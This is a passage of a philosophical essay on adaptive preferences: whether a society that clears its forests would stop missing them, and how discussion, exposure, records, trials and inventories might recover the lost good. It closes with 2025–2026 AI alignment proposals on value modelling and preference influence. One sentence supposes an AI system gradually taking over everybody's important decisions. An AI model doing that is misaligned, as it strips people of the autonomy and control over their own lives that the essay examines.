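On the other hand, two children who like each other can become friends without knowing that friendship existed in the past or waiting for a planner to provide it. Unless a society actively kept people apart, each generation would probably rediscover friendship and notice how good it was. Residents can't produce a marsh this way, so the ecological evidence is probably too pessimistic about goods that people can easily make for themselves.

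Lack of friends also tends to hurt, and the study of tweets gives some reason to think that people can stay uncomfortable with something after it stops surprising them. Lonely residents might go on feeling lonely even if everybody considered loneliness normal. They would be less likely to complain, but researchers could still investigate the feeling.

It is harder to predict whether people would notice that they lacked autonomy. Small children object when adults decide everything for them, which suggests that people don't need to be taught to want some control. But they may need examples to want more than that. Someone who chooses her own clothes and meals might not think of choosing her own work if nobody in her society ever had. Douglass could compare himself with the boys in the street. If an AI system gradually took over everybody's important decisions to the same extent, people born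 afterwards would have nobody with more control to compare themselves with. In this respect they would be more like the young fishers than like Douglass.

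## Whether discussion can recover a good that people no longer want

A review could include debate as well as complaints. Residents who don't want a forest could still debate whether forests are good for people, and if they decided that forests are, they could add wild nature to the list before any of them wanted it. Sen, Nussbaum and Khader all expect discussion to correct some of what people have learned to accept, though they differ about who should take part and what the participants should start from.

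### Sen's distant observers

Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, calls an observation "positionally objective" if anyone in the same position would make it. A position can include what a person has learned as well as where she stands. To find out how things are regardless of position, people have to compare observations from several positions, and Sen warns that there may be no single account that fits them all. Baujard and Gilardone (2016) think readers have paid too much attention to capability in Sen's work and too little to this idea.

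A positionally objective belief can still be false. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen imagines someone who sees that the sun and the moon look the same size. Knowing nothing about the effect of distance, she concludes that it would take equally long to go round either. Sen calls this an objective illusion. His social example is a country that discourages women from studying science, where people correctly observe that there are few successful women scientists but wrongly conclude that women are bad at science. The residents of the forest society could likewise see healthy, cheerful people living without forests and conclude that people don't need forests.

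Sen's remedy is to consult observers from elsewhere. In countries that give women better opportunities, women do as well in science as men, and knowing this undermines the mistaken conclusion that women are less capable in science. He calls this approach "open impartiality" and takes it from Adam Smith, who advised people to examine their conduct as any fair spectator would, including one from a distant society. Smith's example was infanticide in ancient Athens, which even Plato and Aristotle supported. Sen adds that they were unfamiliar with societies that functioned well without it.

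Sen contrasts this with the "closed" impartiality he finds in John Rawls's theory of justice, where people choose principles for their own society without knowing their place in it. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich or poor can't favor herself, but she can still hold a prejudice that everyone around her shares. Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, replies that Rawls's theory readily allows open impartiality. Either way, the residents would still need someone outside to consult.

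The residents would still make the decision. In *The Idea of Justice*, a foreign view matters because it may reflect experience that local people lack, but they may reject it after considering it properly. So if a visitor from a wooded country asked the residents why they had kept no woods, they would owe her a serious answer, but they wouldn't necessarily have to plant any.

A coin toss example in the 1992 lecture helps show how much weight the visitor's view deserves. One person has seen how the coin landed, and another hasn't. The person who hasn't looked can reasonably bet at even odds, but anyone who wants to know the result should ask the one who has. The visitor has lived both with and without forests, so she too has seen something the residents haven't. However, people who know forests well can disagree about how much forests matter, whereas people who see the same coin agree on how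 it landed.

Sen also argues in the lecture that criticism can come from inside a society. Living in a country that reserves skilled work for men doesn't force anyone to believe that women lack the skill, and some people there will reject the belief. Those critics, though, can see women doing other difficult things well. A critic in the forest society could rightly point out that being cheerful doesn't prove that nothing is missing, but this gives her no particular reason to suggest forests.

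Sen also says in the lecture that an agreement among a fixed group of people can't settle decisions that affect who will exist, whereas an outside spectator can still judge them. Clearing a forest may be such a decision, since most of the people who will live without it haven't been born. However, a spectator's judgment lacks the moral force of an agreement among everyone concerned.

### Informed desire and a broad idea of flourishing

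Nussbaum uses Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. People compare a general account of what matters with the judgments they feel surest about, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. She uses informed desire as a check, meaning what people want when they have decent information and nobody is intimidating them. It can't overrule the list by itself, but if many people in these conditions want something that isn't listed, the list should probably be reconsidered. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum says that discussions in India led her to put more emphasis on bodily integrity, property and employment, and dignity.

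The people who prompted these changes could already say what they wanted, and a woman with no land in her own name could see that men owned land. In the forest society, a survey of informed desires would reveal little about forests unless informing people included taking them to a forest.

But reflective equilibrium doesn't depend entirely on desire. Suppose the residents keep tame animals and are sure that caring for an animal is good in itself, apart from any comfort it brings. Someone could ask why this should apply only to animals that people own. If the residents found no good answer, they might conclude that wild animals are worth having too, though none of them had ever wished to see one. This would restore the belief without the desire. It works only if they still hold some related conviction, and they could also reject the conclusion by deciding that they valued their pets for comfort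 after all.

Khader proposes what she calls deliberative perfectionism. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, public institutions that want to help people with harmful adaptive preferences should start with a vague, minimal idea of human flourishing, then work out with those people what it means in their lives. Khader keeps the idea vague because a detailed one might impose the outsiders' way of life and leave less room for people in different cultures to find common ground. She also thinks that working out the aims and methods together answers the charge that such help is paternalistic.

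Vagueness is an advantage when a list is incomplete, because nobody has to name every good before the discussion begins. But the participants will have to fill in the details from what they know and want. Organizers from outside can suggest possibilities that local people haven't considered, but if the forest society's own planning office organizes a discussion of flourishing, it could easily produce health, safety, comfort, company and entertainment again.

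Khader's method also assumes that people prefer to flourish. She admits that some don't, and that these cases are difficult for her theory. The reviewer suggests that she could answer by asking how such preferences reinforce oppression and so harm other people. A similar argument would apply to a resident who truly doesn't want a forest, since her vote to clear one affects other people too.

### How exposure changes what people want

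Discussion may work better if people see the good as well as hear about it. In 1984 the Self-Employed Women's Association, a trade union of poor women in India, began teaching members to make videos, including some who couldn't read. They filmed women such as street vendors talking about their work, and the union played the tapes to other members. Seeing a woman who does the same job may help a doubtful viewer believe that her own life could be different. But the viewers had already joined a union, so they probably wanted change before they saw any video.

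A 1993 change to India's constitution allowed a better test by reserving a third of village council leaderships for women. In part of West Bengal, officials picked the villages at random. Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, analyzed 8,453 surveys of adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. They compared villages where the post had been reserved for a woman in two elections with villages where it had never been reserved. The gap between parents' aspirations for sons and for daughters was 25% smaller where women had led, and the gap between boys' and girls' own aspirations was 32% smaller. In those villages, girls had also caught up with boys in schooling. The researchers found no change in the jobs open to young women, so they attribute the effect mainly to the leaders' example.

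Cable television seems to have had a comparable effect. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed people in rural India for three years, as cable reached some of their villages. After it arrived, women were less accepting of domestic violence and less likely to prefer sons, and they reported more autonomy. Some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with about five years of schooling. The villages that got cable were not a random sample, so other things may have been changing there. Women might also have learned from television which answers sound modern, but that would not so easily explain why fertility fell too.

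In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen reports that Indian women became less happy with their health as women's organizations and others made female deprivation a political issue. He welcomes the change because he thinks the better understanding behind it helped reduce the bias against women in death rates. The women near Mahabubnagar also complained more after they learned from a programme that life could be better.

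None of this shows that exposure revives a lost want, because nobody recorded whether these people had ever held the want before. It is much better evidence that exposure can produce wants in people who never formed them, which should encourage anyone who hopes to interest the forester's granddaughter in forests. But in both cases someone already had the good. The girls in West Bengal saw a real woman running the council, and television viewers saw actresses living as some women in Indian cities really did. The same television channels also carried advertisements, so a new want doesn't prove that the thing is worth having.

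### A world with no outside

Suppose now that the forest society covers the whole world, and the last person who remembers a forest has died. Consulting distant observers would add no new information about forests, because they would have the same gap in their experience as everyone else. The residents could try to imagine a spectator who knew forests, but they would have to make her up from what they already knew. Sen concedes in *The Idea of Justice* that people can broaden their view but never get entirely beyond their own experience.

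The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses a case in which people seem to have managed without outsiders. Her *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) draws on a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller about Carmita Wood, who worked for eight years in a physics department at Cornell University. A professor there repeatedly molested her. She developed back and neck pain, asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and left. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had quit. She didn't know how to describe what had happened, gave "personal reasons", and didn't get the benefits.

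In 1975 Wood talked with a group of women at the university, and they discovered that they had all been through something similar and had never told anyone. They decided to hold a public meeting but needed a name for the problem to put on the posters. They considered phrases like "sexual intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". Fricker says women like Wood had suffered a "hermeneutical injustice". They couldn't make sense of an important part of their experience, even to themselves, because women had too little influence over the concepts everybody used.

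The case is good evidence that people can create a missing concept by talking among themselves. But Wood hadn't adapted in the sense of no longer wanting anything different. She was in pain, she knew who was causing it, and she wanted him to stop. The group supplied a word and the knowledge that she wasn't alone. If the women had felt no distress, they would have had little to compare.

Harassment also consists of incidents that its victims could describe, whereas a missing forest produces none. Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* (1963) is closer to the forest case. It describes American housewives who had comfortable lives but felt unhappy without knowing why, which Friedan called "the problem that has no name". She argued that they lacked work and purposes of their own. So people can trace a vague discomfort to something absent, but these women still had examples of what they lacked,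 since their husbands left for work each morning and some women in their society had careers.

Residents of a world without forests would have less evidence to work from. A group of restless people might notice that they all feel better by the ponds, especially the one where the planners have stopped cutting the reeds. Someone might suggest that they like places nobody has arranged for them, and propose leaving a larger area alone. The residents could plausibly rediscover wild nature for themselves this way, but only if their restlessness lasted long enough for them to discuss it and some neglected place survived. An efficient system might already have treated the restlessness and tidied up the neglected places.

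### Communities under different lists

A society could take precautions before its members' wants changed. One is to keep several communities that follow different lists, so that no single list covers everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each list has an even chance of omitting wild nature. If five communities write their lists independently, the chance that all five omit it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all copy one list, the chance is 50%, the same as for a single community. Even a 30% risk that they all copied one list would raise the overall chance from about 3% to about 17%.

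Visitors from a wooded community could help in all three cases where people don't miss a forest. They could take the old forester back into a wood, give his granddaughter her first walk in one, and explain to her children what "wild" means. The drawback is that some children will grow up in communities whose lists lack something important. Planners who became confident that one list was best would also have to resist imposing it everywhere, which could mean letting some people live worse lives so that others might learn from them.

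Trade and imitation could gradually make the communities alike. The communities might also stay different but learn nothing from each other, if each attributes the others' praise for unfamiliar goods to upbringing. The forest society could reduce this second risk by exchanging people instead of reports, since a fellow resident who has spent a year in a wooded community is harder to dismiss than a foreigner.

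### Records and trials

Old records can partly replace foreign visitors. Before clearing a wood, officials could ask the people who used it what they would give up to keep it, and why, then consult the answers at later reviews. Such records would be most useful with people who no longer want something they once wanted. If the forester now says he never much liked forests, he would have to explain why he said otherwise thirty years earlier. Records can also preserve the concept of a wild place, but they would help his granddaughter less, because she can learn that people loved forests without coming to love them herself.

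Keeping records is cheap, though some people will object to a government file on their wishes. The records mostly fail by leaving things out, because people seldom mention what they take for granted. People surveyed before the clearing might ask for better clinics and never mention birdsong. Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people seemed to assemble their preferences while answering, so that their answers changed with the wording of a question or when they were asked to price something instead of choosing it. Officials should therefore keep the questions along with the answers.

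Trials would help people who never formed a want. Each year the society could randomly choose some residents to do something the list doesn't cover, such as spending a month in a marsh. It would need a second group to do something equally new, perhaps learning an indoor sport, because people may enjoy any change of routine. Suppose each group has 100 people, and a year later 60 of the marsh group want to repeat the experience, compared with 25 of the sport group. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points, so a gap of 35 would be fairly strong evidence that marshes offer something the residents had lacked.

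The society can hold this trial only if it still has a marsh, so it would have to keep a sample of anything it might later want to try, on land that could have held housing. Short trials also favor goods that people enjoy quickly. After a month of violin lessons, few beginners would sound good enough to want another month, even if playing well is a large part of some people's happiness. Somebody also has to choose what to test, and a committee that grew up without any idea of wildness might spend decades testing new kinds of theatre instead. Since trying many things also produces false discoveries, a promising result should probably lead to a longer trial before it changes the list.

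### Protecting people who still object

Protecting dissenters can preserve some influence for the last people who have a want, though it doesn't stop anyone from losing it. Suppose 1% of residents still miss forests. They would lose any vote, but the society could promise a trial whenever 1% of residents make the same complaint at two reviews in a row. Dissenters can also pass on the want, or at least the concept, by taking children to a surviving marsh and talking about it at dinner. Protection is therefore most useful against slow change between generations, in which children never form a want that their parents gave up.

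Reviewers would have to spend time on many fruitless complaints. If each resident could support one complaint, as many as 100 groups could reach the 1% threshold. Raising the threshold to 5% would limit the number of groups to 20 but exclude the people who miss forests.

The rule could also fail without anyone silencing the dissenters, because counsellors who relieve people's grief could bring the group below 1% before the next review. The society could ask counsellors to record what people were grieving for before treating them, and could let residents refuse help if they would rather go on missing forests. Neither precaution would do much good after the last such resident had died.

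### Measures that don't rely on wants

Sen estimated the number of missing women in India from population figures, without asking women whether they felt deprived. Reviewers in the forest society could similarly look at illness, sleep and people's moods at random times of day. Such measures can work no matter why people stopped missing a good, and they are particularly useful when nobody has a concept for it. But they detect only effects, so they will show nothing if gardens and films have replaced everything forests did for health and mood.

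Reviewers could also keep an inventory of as many as possible of the activities people did in some base year, and check at each review which of them nobody can do any more. They wouldn't have to decide beforehand which activities were valuable, so the inventory would avoid the problem that list-based tests protect only the goods already listed. In the forest society, it would show that walking in unmanaged woods had become impossible.

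An inventory of activities that have become impossible since a base year would also include fighting a legal duel and being apprenticed as a chimney sweep's climbing boy. Most disappearances would be no cause for regret, and reviewers would have to pick out the ones that matter using judgment that may itself have adapted. A thorough inventory would require close observation of people's lives, and it would miss anything that had already vanished by the base year. The measure could also become a target. A system required to keep every activity possible might comply by maintaining one fenced wood that residents could enter by applying six months ahead.

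The precautions can make up for some of each other's weaknesses when used together. Reviewers could learn from the inventory that woodland walks had disappeared, from old testimony why people used to care about them, and from a trial whether anyone still would. A rule protecting dissenters could require the trial even if most residents saw no need for it. But all this depends on preparations made before the clearing. Reviewers who began a century later, with no testimony and no surviving wood, would have to persuade the society to grow a forest for an experiment, and most of its members might not live to see the result.

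### What AI researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value". These would represent a person's reasons as well as how she ranks outcomes, which is all a preference model records. For example, a thick model could represent that she cares about her health so that she can be there for her children. Edelman and colleagues want such models to distinguish people who have reconsidered what is important, in a way they would endorse on reflection, from people whose values have drifted or deteriorated under pressure or manipulation. They argue that preference models can't do this and would treat society's rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change of taste.

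Much of this concerns outside influence, but one of the examples is close to passive adaptation. Political pressure leads schools to concentrate on standardized test scores. Public debate then centers on how to raise the scores, and the goal of producing creative or well-rounded citizens goes unstated. This can happen without anyone talking parents out of wanting creative children. In the forest society's reviews, residents could likewise debate how to improve the listed goods and never ask about others.

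A record of why people valued something could help recover it. If a system knew that people had valued forests partly because nobody had designed them, it could ask their grandchildren whether they had anything like that in their own lives. But a model built only from what people care about now would not contain that reason. It also couldn't classify the grandchildren's values as having changed in a bad way, since they never held any others. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

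*Constructive Alignment* proposes that designers regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. Designers should aim for preferences that develop coherently, that people endorse on reflection, and that rest on good information, while limiting manipulation and leaving people empowered when the future is uncertain. The paper argues that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. On that broad view, clearing a forest could count as influence even if the system never mentions forests.

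The criteria are better at detecting manipulation than adaptation. The grandchildren may have coherent preferences and endorse them on reflection, and nobody has manipulated them. Only the requirements about information and empowerment might reveal a problem, and only if being well informed includes knowing what forests were like. *Constructive Alignment* also cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that early conditions shape people's core values and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. If so, a designer who monitored each resident's preferences could miss most of the change, because it could happen without any resident changing their mind.

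*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) comes closer to measuring the loss directly. It defines a system's value as what the system adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Ruan warns that a system can become very effective at satisfying wants that it helped to create or narrow. In this theory, a gain in one dimension can't compensate for a loss in another below certain critical thresholds, so more theatres might not make up for losing the last forest.

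This approach can count a loss that nobody minds, since capabilities don't depend on what people want. But Ruan requires evaluators to specify the relevant dimensions and baselines before they begin, and they could leave out wild nature as easily as anyone else who writes a list. The article's examples include health, relationships, meaning and planetary conditions. Concern for planetary conditions might protect a forest that stores carbon but still allow the planners to close it to visitors.

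Ruan also says that value should preserve people's agency. If agency includes being able to revise one's ends, a system could protect it without knowing which good its list omits. Protecting agency is fairly straightforward as a rule against manipulation, but passive adaptation requires more. Even if nobody prevents a resident from wanting a forest, she can't do much to revise her view of forests if none exist and she has never heard of one. She would need a way to learn how other people have lived and somewhere to try living that way herself. A system that provided both would leave some land wild even though its list gave it no reason to. But it couldn't keep a sample of everything people might one day value, so somebody would have to choose what to save based on their idea of a good life at the time.
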